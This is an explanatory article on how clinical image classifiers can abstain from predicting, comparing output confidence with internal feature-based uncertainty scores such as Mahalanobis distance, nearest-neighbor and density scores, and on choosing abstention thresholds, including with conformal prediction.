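# Setting abstention thresholds from internal uncertainty signals in clinical decision support

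## What it means for a clinical model to abstain

A clinical prediction model uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray or a series of blood results, to estimate a diagnosis or the chance of a later event. Most of these models return an answer for every case, but some can abstain, which means they withhold a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. In medicine, *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) compares abstaining to a doctor consulting a colleague about an unusual patient, and notes that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

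To abstain, a model needs a score for how much each prediction can be trusted and a threshold below which it withholds the prediction. Much of the difficulty is in finding a reliable score, because the obvious candidate, the probability the model assigns to its answer, can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). It was trained mostly on X-rays of patients standing in front of one manufacturer's fixed machine. A radiographer then uses another manufacturer's portable unit to X-ray a patient who cannot get out of bed. The patient has edema, but the classifier puts the probability at 2% and reports the X-ray as clear.

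The classifier's output confidence here is 98%. Output confidence is any score that comes from the model's final output, most simply the probability of the class it picked. If the hospital has set the software to abstain whenever that number falls below 80%, it won't abstain on this case. This is a silent failure, a wrong prediction that the system's warning score does not flag. With a better warning score, the model would have abstained. If the software then put the X-ray in a radiologist's queue, that would be a deferral, an abstention that sends the case to a clinician for a decision. Not every abstention is a deferral, since some systems abstain without telling anyone.

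The patient is invented, but Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found many misses of this kind. They trained two classifiers on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi with the cut-offs they had tuned at NIH. One classifier caught 42% of edema cases at NIH but only one of the 121 X-rays with edema (0.8%) at Stanford. Its raw outputs at Stanford still ranked an X-ray with edema above one without it more than 82% of the time, so the fixed cut-off caused much of the drop. Reviewing the X-rays that scored just below the cut-off would have found some of the missed patients.

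Confident errors are harder to catch by abstaining. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that confidently mistook an apple for a prosthesis in an AI-generated chest X-ray. The same model's confidence did drop on Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, so a confidence score sometimes reflects an unusual input. The report calls this signal unreliable, and the system it describes uses a separate check to reject inputs that it identifies as unlike the training data.

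### What hidden-layer features are

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. An X-ray enters as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies those values by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the last layer's outputs mostly match the labels on the training images. Engineers call the layers in between hidden because nobody specifies what their numbers should be.

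The last hidden layer represents the X-ray as a list of numbers called features. TorchXRayVision, a public chest X-ray model, produces 1,024 features per image. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

If the model used only two features, they could serve as coordinates, and each X-ray would be a point on a sheet of paper. In this example, the final layer's boundary runs down the middle of the page, with edema to the right and no edema to the left, and confidence rises with distance from the line. Training images without edema cluster two units to the left, where the model's confidence that there is no edema is 88% under the usual logistic formula. The image from the portable machine lands four units to the left and far up the page, where there are no training images.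 Its confidence is 98%, because the calculation uses only the point's distance from the boundary and ignores the lack of training images nearby.

An internal signal is a score computed from the features themselves, such as a case's distance from the training cases or the density of training cases nearby. On the sheet of paper, it would mark the portable X-ray as an outlier.

Real features carry information about the imaging machine. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained a simple classifier to name the maker of an X-ray machine from features alone. It picked the right maker out of 15 for 86% of images, while always guessing the most common maker would have been right for 32%. In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025), CT scans of a phantom, a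 body-shaped dummy, cluster by scanner maker in the features of two networks. Because the scans are of a dummy, differences between patients cannot be the cause.

This gives an internal signal a fair chance of detecting a new scanner. But *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) warns that scanner, protocol and patient demographics can dominate the distances between scans, so that a scan's nearest neighbors share its acquisition settings but have different diseases. A signal built on such distances may flag scans from a machine that the classifier handles well.

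### Two reasons to abstain

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two situations in which a model is likely to be wrong. In the first, the case is ambiguous between classes the model knows. For example, early pneumonia and mild edema can both appear as haze, and the image may not contain enough information to tell them apart. Ambiguity also arises when a model is too simple to represent the true pattern. More training data of the same kind does not fix either problem. In the second, the case is novel, meaning it is unlike anything in the training set, so the model has to extrapolate.

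Output confidence is meant to detect ambiguity. When two classes fit about equally well, their probabilities are nearly equal and the top one is low. It detects novelty poorly, because softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these". Internal signals are meant to detect novelty, but they can miss ambiguity. For example, a hazy X-ray from the usual machine can fall in the densest part of the training data and still lie on the boundary between two classes.

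Ensemble disagreement, meaning how far the predictions of several trained copies of a model differ, belongs with neither. Kompa and colleagues fitted a heart disease model 1,000 times on resampled data. Two patients had similar estimated risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the predictions was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. They would gather more information about the patient with the larger standard deviation.

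Some errors escape both output confidence and internal signals. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, plotted skin-lesion images by their hidden features and found malignant lesions from a new hospital deep inside the benign cluster. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data. The classifier labeled them benign with high confidence, and a distance score would not have flagged them either, since they had plenty of benign neighbors. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, similarly report that existing detectors struggle with subtle errors on chest X-rays that resemble the training set.

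### How new data come to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Bungert and colleagues sort shifts in medical images by cause. Corruption shift covers damage to the image, such as motion blur, noise or wrong brightness. Acquisition shift comes from a new site with different scanners and protocols. Manifestation shift occurs when a disease appears in a form that was missing from the training data.

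A model does not always perform worse on images from a new scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on X-rays from another's, then did the reverse. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other.

The disease rate can also change while each image still looks ordinary. A score computed from one case at a time cannot detect this shift.

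Hospitals rarely differ in only one of these ways. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, edema appeared in 2% of the NIH images and 17% of the Stanford ones. Among images with a recorded view, front-to-back views, which are typical for patients in bed, made up 38% at NIH and 84% at Stanford. The NIH labels came from automated reading of radiology reports and the Stanford labels from panels of radiologists, so part of the gap in edema rates may be an artifact of the labeling.

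### Measures of accuracy and of warning

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it changes with the disease rate even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 ill patients and 98 healthy ones, so 14% of its flags are correct. If 170 are ill, it flags 136 ill patients and 83 healthy ones, so 62% of its flags are correct.

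Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* reports wide variation among seven commercial chest X-ray tools. Sensitivity ranged from 21% to 78%, specificity from 59% to 98%, and positive predictive value from 1.5% to 28%. Even for the tool with the highest positive predictive value, more than seven in ten flags were wrong.

Researchers use the same measures for a warning score, with "wrong prediction" in place of "disease". Sensitivity is then the share of the model's errors that the score flags.

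Unlike these measures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where someone sets the threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Its meaning for a hospital depends on which cases count as positive, and papers on abstention commonly define them in one of two ways.

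In out-of-distribution detection, the positives are cases unlike the training data, whether or not the model gets them right. Results vary widely with the unfamiliar cases chosen for testing. The detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) reached an AUROC of 1.00 on scans of other organs, which hospitals seldom need help to spot, but only about 0.70 on scans from other patient populations and 0.68 on unfamiliar diagnoses.

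In failure detection, the positives are the model's wrong predictions, whatever caused them. Chapagai and colleagues found that the distance between the output and the cut-off was the best single confidence score in five of six tests on flagged findings, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69. This means a correct flag was farther from the cut-off than a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs well does not guarantee detecting errors well. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested software that outlines organs and tumors, and found that it succeeded on some scans unlike its training data and failed on some familiar ones. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) concluded from six imaging datasets that better out-of-distribution detection need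 not mean better error detection. However, they looked only at errors on familiar data, where one would expect a novelty detector to do worst.

### Ten cases, ranked by confidence

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the abstention rate is the share it doesn't. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

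In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels ten X-rays, ranked by output confidence from highest to lowest. It gets the second, eighth and tenth wrong. Each row below shows what happens if the model answers that case and every case above it.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Wrong answers so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | wrong | 20% | 1 | 0.50 |
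| 3 | right | 30% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | right | 40% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 0.30 |

If the model answers all ten cases, its error rate is 30%. At 70% coverage, it refers three cases to a clinician, including two it had wrong, and its error rate on the other seven is 14%. The remaining error is a silent failure. That case ranks second in confidence, so the model would have to abstain on nine of the ten cases to catch it.

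The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the table in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced steps of coverage. Here that average is 0.237. It would have been 0.065 if the three mistakes had been at the bottom of the ranking, and the difference of 0.172 is called the excess AURC. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which studies silent failures on non-medical images, uses excess AURC as its main measure to compare networks of unequal accuracy. The failure-detection AUROC for the same ten cases is 0.67, because the correct prediction ranks higher in 14 of the 21 possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction.

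Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the AURC. The mistake in second place enters nine of the ten rows and accounts for about 82% of the total. It weighs most in the top rows, where the number of mistakes is divided by only a few answered cases. This weight is a by-product of the division and doesn't reflect harm to patients, though a hospital might want confident mistakes to count extra. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of silent failures by all cases, answered or not, and take the area under that curve, the AUGRC. Averaged over the same ten steps, the AUGRC is 0.13, and the second-place mistake's share falls to 69%. They also argue that the excess AURC still depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, although it is meant to remove that dependence.

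### Why calibration does not prevent silent failure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 95% of the predictions it makes at 95% confidence are correct. Bungert and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can still fail silently in large numbers.

Calibration describes groups of cases, while abstention requires distinguishing one case from another. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 X-rays. Fifty of its predictions are wrong, but they have the same score as the 950 correct ones, so a 90% threshold accepts all 1,000 and a 96% threshold rejects them all. Conversely, halving every confidence score a model produces ruins its calibration but doesn't change the ranking of cases or the risk-coverage curve.

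Calibration can also hide a shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer may have to choose which group to calibrate for. Even when confidence matches average accuracy, accuracy can differ widely between groups. Suppose 900 of those 1,000 X-rays come from the familiar machine, with 99% of predictions correct, and 100 come from the portable unit, with 59% correct. The model makes 9 errors in the first group and 41 in the second, 50 in all, so it is still perfectly calibrated at 95%. A clinician with time to recheck only 100 X-rays would want the ones from the portable unit, but output confidence doesn't show which those are.

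## How distance and density scores are computed

Distance and density scores compare a case's hidden features with those of the training cases, so they might identify the portable X-rays in the last example, which output confidence can't. Computing them doesn't require retraining the classifier. An engineer runs the training cases through the finished classifier once more, records their features and stores a summary, and the software compares each new case with that summary.

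### From an image to a number

Most distance and density scores use the output of the last hidden layer, although any layer can be used. In an image network, a layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, average each map into a single number, which is common practice. A layer with 512 maps then gives a vector of 512 numbers, written $z$. Averaging preserves how much of each pattern the image contains but loses its location.

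The next step is to fit a reference distribution to the training cases. For each class $c$, the mean $\mu_c$ is the average vector of its training cases. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the $N$ training cases spread around their class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i\,\in\,c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) uses one matrix for all classes, as here, so every training case contributes to it. Anthony and Kamnitsas compute a separate matrix for each class.

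The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new case $z$ to class $c$ is

$$d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

and the score is the smallest $d_c$ over all classes. An X-ray with edema only has to resemble other X-rays with edema, so its distance from the healthy ones doesn't count against it. The software abstains when the score exceeds a threshold. Many papers put a minus sign in front so that high values mean "familiar".

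### Two features, worked by hand

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $(x, y)$ from the mean is then $x^2/4 + y^2/0.25$. The point (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 2.25/0.25 = 9. Although (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, it is more unusual because the second feature varies much less. It is three standard deviations from the mean, while (3, 0) is one and a half.

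The other entries of the matrix matter when features are correlated. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The point (1, 1) scores 1.1 and the point (1, −1) scores 10, although both are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance and none of their coordinates is unusual by itself. The second point scores higher because a high value of one feature rarely occurs with a low value of the other.

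### Two corrections to the distance

Small contributions to the distance add up when there are hundreds of features. Ren and colleagues rewrite the distance as a sum over independent directions, $\sum_j l_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $l_j$ is the case's position along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training cases along it. They trained a classifier on one set of small photographs and used the distance to try to detect photographs from another set with different classes. The unfamiliar photographs stood out only in the 120 directions with the highest variance. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every photograph's distance, which obscured the difference and resulted in an AUROC of 0.75.

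Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance $d_0$, measured to a single distribution fitted to all training cases regardless of class:

$$d_c^{\,rel}(z) = d_c(z) - d_0(z)$$

This raised the AUROC to 0.81. In a simple example, two equally large classes are centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with variance 1 in both features. The pooled cases have variances of 10 and 1. A new case at (0, 0), midway between the classes, has a plain score of 9 and a background distance of 0, so its relative score is 9. A case at (3, 3) also has a plain score of 9, but its background distance is 9.9, so its relative score is 9 − 9.9 = −0.9. Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of the second feature, which does not help separate the classes.

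That is useful if the second feature is noise. But if it reflects the type of scanner, a case at (3, 10) from an unfamiliar scanner also gets −0.9, and the relative score fails to flag it. This may partly explain why the method did badly in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 24 scores on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. On unfamiliar images from related medical settings, plain Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.79 and the relative version 0.64. Ren and colleagues themselves found that the relative score helped little in most of their tests on large pretrained networks after fine-tuning them on the familiar classes.

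The length of the feature vector can also distort the score. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in several networks these lengths varied far more than they would under the bell-shaped distribution the method assumes. Images with short vectors received low distance scores whether or not the training data contained similar images. A plain black image activates few features, so its vector is short and it can be scored as familiar. With one network, the Mahalanobis score failed 10 of 17 simple tests on synthetic images that should have been easy to reject.

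Mahalanobis++ divides every vector by its length, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring a new case, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). With this change, the same network failed none of the 17 tests. Müller and Hein also compared the two scores on 44 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. The average share of unfamiliar photographs accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% with Mahalanobis++. Three networks did not benefit, and in two of those the vector lengths were already well behaved.

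### Neighbors and densities

All the scores so far treat a class as one oval cloud. If the class consists of two clusters, such as adults and children, its mean falls between them, and a case in that gap gets a typical score.

Nearest-neighbor scores avoid this by keeping the training vectors themselves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each vector to length 1, measure the straight-line distance from the new case to every stored one, and take the $k$-th smallest as the score:

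$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k=1$, a single odd training case would make everything around it look familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for 50,000 training photographs and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Without scaling the vectors to length 1, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted was 61 percentage points higher. For vectors of length 1, this distance ranks stored cases exactly as cosine similarity does, which comes up again with the sepsis model.

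It is unclear whether nearest-neighbor scores work better than the Mahalanobis distance. On one standard ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbor score wrongly accepted 55% of unfamiliar photographs, compared with 87% for the Mahalanobis distance. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the plain Mahalanobis distance did better, with an average of 42.5% compared with 48.9% for nearest-neighbor scores. Nearest-neighbor scores also did worse in the medical comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.72.

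Kernel density estimation also keeps training cases, but uses them to estimate how common a value is. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, put a small bump on each stored value of a feature and average the heights of the bumps at the new value:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-(z-z_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the stored values are 1, 2 and 6, and the width $\sigma$ is 1. A new value of 1.5 has a density score of 0.52, while 4 has a score of only 0.012, even though 4 is closer to the average of the three stored values. A much larger $\sigma$ would hide the gap around 4, and a much smaller one would make everything except near-copies of the training cases look rare. Erdil and colleagues set the width from the distances between neighboring training values.

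Density estimates become unreliable as the number of features grows, so the method estimates a separate density for each feature map at every layer and takes a weighted sum. Fitting the weights requires examples of unfamiliar images, and the method uses training images with small, deliberately disruptive changes as substitutes. The densities themselves don't depend on class labels, so the method also suits networks that outline organs, and the tests included brain MRI. But because it treats features one at a time, it can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1, −1) in the correlated example above. Their coordinates are equally common, so the two points get the same density for each feature and the same weighted sum, whatever the weights.

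### Residuals and pairs of feature maps

In the sheet-of-paper example, the final layer did not use the portable X-ray's height on the page. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds a score from the part of the features that carries this kind of information. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then splits each new feature vector into a part along those directions and a remainder, called the residual. The residual is long when the case differs from the training data in directions where training cases vary little.

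ViM (virtual-logit matching) then treats the residual as evidence for an extra class. A logit is a class's raw score before softmax. Wang and colleagues multiply the residual $r$ by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training cases it is on average as large as the top logit, and add it to the softmax:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_{c} e^{l_c}}$$

The extra class gives softmax a "none of these" option, which it otherwise lacks. Suppose the two real classes have logits of 4 and 1. If the extra class has a logit, $\alpha r$, of 2, it gets a probability of 11%. If the residual $r$ then triples, that probability rises to 88%.

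ViM had the second-highest average AUROC of the 24 scores in the medical comparison, at 0.81, just ahead of the residual alone at 0.80. On surgical frames with moderate smoke, however, Gutbrod and colleagues found that ViM did clearly worse than the residual alone. They attributed this to ViM's logit-based half, which had an AUROC of 0.24 by itself. The classifier was more confident on the smoky frames than on the clear ones.

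Averaging each feature map into one number loses information about whether two patterns appeared in the same place, which Gram matrices keep. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, multiply each pair of maps position by position and add up the products, so the sum is large when both patterns are strong in the same places. They do this at every layer and record the lowest and highest value of each sum among the training images of each predicted class. The further a new image's values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class, the more suspicious it is. If the stored range is 10 to 20, a value of 15 adds nothing and a value of 25 adds (25 − 20)/20 = 0.25. The score is the sum of each layer's total deviation divided by that total's typical size on held-out images.

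A layer with 512 feature maps has 131,328 pairwise values, counting each map paired with itself. Sastry and Oore replace them with 512 row sums, which lowers performance by less than half a percentage point. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) adapts the method to skin images.

### When the model is closed

These scores need a model's hidden features, but many deployed products return only a result. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) use features from a separate model to score the output of software that outlines organs. They draw the software's outline on the scan as a translucent orange patch and pass each slice through DINOv3, a general-purpose image model trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They average DINOv3's features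 over the outlined region, then measure the Mahalanobis++ distance from that average to reference cases with correct outlines.

Whole-image features worked poorly because they captured how a site's scans look rather than whether the outline was right. When prostate scans were ranked within each hospital, the excess AURC was 0.073 with whole-image features and 0.030 with the orange patch and the focus on the outlined region.

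A distance computed from another model's features can reveal a difference that the deployed model doesn't represent, but it can also flag one that the deployed model handles well. Computing it requires reference cases on which the deployed model works well. Joham and colleagues used that model's training data, which a hospital with a closed product may not have.

### No single layer suits every artifact

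Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the usual practice of computing the Mahalanobis score from the last hidden layer. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. They pasted gray squares at random positions onto held-out X-rays and computed the score after every operation in the network. The score detected the squares best in early layers and did poorly in the last hidden layer. When they used white rings instead, the score worked best at a different depth.

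They then tested real differences between patients. After labeling half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert by hand, they trained networks on patients with no medical devices to detect fluid around the lungs, and tested whether the score could pick out patients with pacemakers. In another test, they trained only on men and tested whether the score could pick out women. The table gives the AUROC for separating these patients from the kind seen in training, for ResNet-18 and for VGG16, another standard network. A module is a single operation in the network.

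| Unfamiliar patients | Network | Output confidence | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 (module 51) |
| With pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 (module 40) |
| Women | ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.72 (module 44) |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.76 (module 43) |

At the last hidden layer, the distance score detected unfamiliar X-rays no better than output confidence did, and neither was much better than guessing. The figures for the best layer are an upper bound, because that layer was selected using the unfamiliar X-rays themselves.

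One response is to add up the distances from all layers. Layers with more feature maps produce larger distances, so the distances need rescaling first. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes dividing each distance by the number of maps in its layer. Each distance can instead be multiplied by a weight fitted to a collection of unfamiliar images. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that the best weights for detecting squares made rings harder to detect, and vice versa.

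They instead propose four detectors, one for each stretch of the network, and abstaining if any of them flags the case. For pacemakers and women together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71%, against 68% for the best weighted sum. They tuned the four thresholds on the same two tasks, so the 71% is also a best-case figure. Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary cases would together flag about 19%.

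A weighted sum over layers ranked first in the comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but they warn that this result may be misleading. Early layers respond to edges and colors, which change with the scanner. The score performed almost perfectly on tumor slides from another species, scanner and laboratory, but much worse when only the type of tumor changed.

A developer who knows what kind of unusual input to expect can choose the layer to suit it. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Anthony and Kamnitsas used distances computed from an early layer of ResNet-18 to detect rulers in skin photographs. The distance score reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for output confidence, but it was worse than confidence at detecting the model's errors.

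### Many features, few cases

A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate. If there are fewer training cases than features, the matrix has no inverse, because the cases don't vary at all in some directions and the formula would divide by zero. With somewhat more cases the formula works, but chance makes the variance in some directions look smaller than it is. If a small sample put the second variance in the first worked example at 0.05 instead of 0.25, the score of (0, 1.5) would rise from 9 to 45.

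Joham and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one that has equal variances and no correlations, in proportions determined by the data. Too much shrinkage undoes the benefit of the Mahalanobis distance. For example, an even blend changes the variances of 4 and 0.25 to 3.06 and 1.19, so (3, 0) scores 2.9 and (0, 1.5) scores 1.9, the reverse of their order without shrinkage.

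The alternative is to use fewer features. Joham and colleagues based a second score only on the shape of the outline. They dropped measurements that were nearly constant, prone to extreme values or redundant, and kept 6 of 14 for the prostate. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) compresses a whole liver scan into two numbers.

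It is hard to know in advance which features to keep. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, kept only the most useful feature directions in four ImageNet networks and raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they chose the directions using the unfamiliar images, and a choice that helped detect one set of images made others harder to detect.

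### Features that leave out the difference

Distance scores cannot detect differences that the features do not contain. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so the two overlapped in its features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. On larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on labeled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with these labels, which no real detector would have, the classifier still confused many of the harder images.

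Something similar happened with the surgical video. The network was trained to name the instrument in view, and moderate smoke often appeared in parts of the frame that contained no instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues think that, as a result, the network barely encoded the smoke, and they expect that a network trained to recognize organs would have encoded it more strongly. A score for unfamiliar cases therefore depends on which features the classifier learned, and two classifiers can give the same image quite different scores.

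### What each score needs in use

Each score is fitted once. After that, the scores differ in what they store, what they compute for each case and how much of the model they require access to.

| Score | Stored data | Work per case | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Class means and a covariance matrix | One distance per class | Hidden features |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | One extra distance | Hidden features |
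| Nearest neighbors | One vector per training case, or a sample of them | A search through the vectors | Hidden features |
| Kernel density | 5,000 training values per feature map | A sum over those values for each map | Feature maps at every layer |
| ViM | Main directions and one constant | About as much as the final layer | Hidden features, logits and final-layer weights |
| Gram matrices | Lowest and highest values per class and layer | Products of feature maps | Feature maps at every layer, predicted class |
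| Foundation-model distance | A mean and a covariance matrix | A pass through a second network | The image and the model's outline |

With 1,024 features and four bytes per number, a covariance matrix takes about 4 megabytes. Storing a vector for each of 100,000 training X-rays takes about 410 megabytes, but a sample may be enough. Sun and colleagues got nearly the same results on ImageNet with a random 1% of the training vectors.

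Computing time is rarely an obstacle. In tests on ImageNet, scoring a photograph took 7.0 milliseconds with output confidence alone, 10.3 with a search through all the training vectors, and 7.0 with a search through a 1% sample of them. The Mahalanobis score took 35.8 milliseconds, but it requires a distance for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas a model that only decides whether edema is present needs two distances.

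Some versions of the Mahalanobis score first adjust the image slightly to move it closer to the nearest class, since familiar images tend to move closer faster than unfamiliar ones. This adjustment requires backpropagation through the network, which needs the full set of weights. Distributing software that uses a nearest-neighbor score also raises a privacy concern, because the software includes a vector derived from each patient it keeps, whereas a Mahalanobis score uses averages over patients.

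## How the threshold is chosen

A hospital can't tell from a distance of 9 alone whether to trust a prediction, so someone has to choose the distance at which the model stops answering. That choice determines how many cases go to clinicians and how many errors go uncaught. The simplest rules for choosing a threshold use only the scores of past cases. Others also require knowing which past predictions were wrong, which can mean waiting for a biopsy or years of follow-up. In the examples below, a high score means an untrustworthy prediction, and the model abstains when the score is above the threshold.

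### A percentile of familiar cases

A developer can set the threshold without knowing any diagnoses, by scoring a set of familiar cases and choosing the value that 95% of the scores fall below. These cases should not have been used to train the model or fit the score, because training cases tend to lie closer to the averages calculated from them than new cases do.

*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets an abstention threshold for a malaria detector designed to run on a cheap portable microscope. The detector labels single blood cells as infected or uninfected, and a Mahalanobis score flags cells unlike the training data. The threshold, 23.27, was meant to reject about 5% of familiar cells. It rejected 5.7% (235 of 4,134) of new cells from the familiar dataset, 92.6% of cells from another site with a different malaria species, 99.7% of white blood cells and 84.3% of parasite eggs.

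The percentile controls only the first of these figures. How many unfamiliar cases the threshold catches depends on how far they lie from the training data. The 95% is also just a convention, since it isn't based on how often the model is wrong or how much harm its errors do.

### The conformal version

Conformal prediction turns the percentile into a rule with a guarantee. The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In split-conformal prediction, the developer keeps $n$ calibration cases apart from the training data, picks a target rejection rate $\alpha$, and uses the $k$-th smallest calibration score as the threshold:

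$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration cases and a 5% target, $k$ is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new familiar case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five. With 18 calibration cases, the formula gives the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the model could never abstain. He and colleagues used this formula. The sepsis model in the next section also has a conformal cutoff, which is 0.05.

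The model is guaranteed to reject a new familiar case with a probability of at most 5%. That probability is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set may reject more or less than 5% of familiar cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true rejection rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. With 999, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, which applies the method to a model that grades spinal canal narrowing, warns that conformal guarantees can fail for subgroups. If one patient in ten is a child, a threshold could reject 32% of children and 2% of adults and still reject 5% of patients overall.

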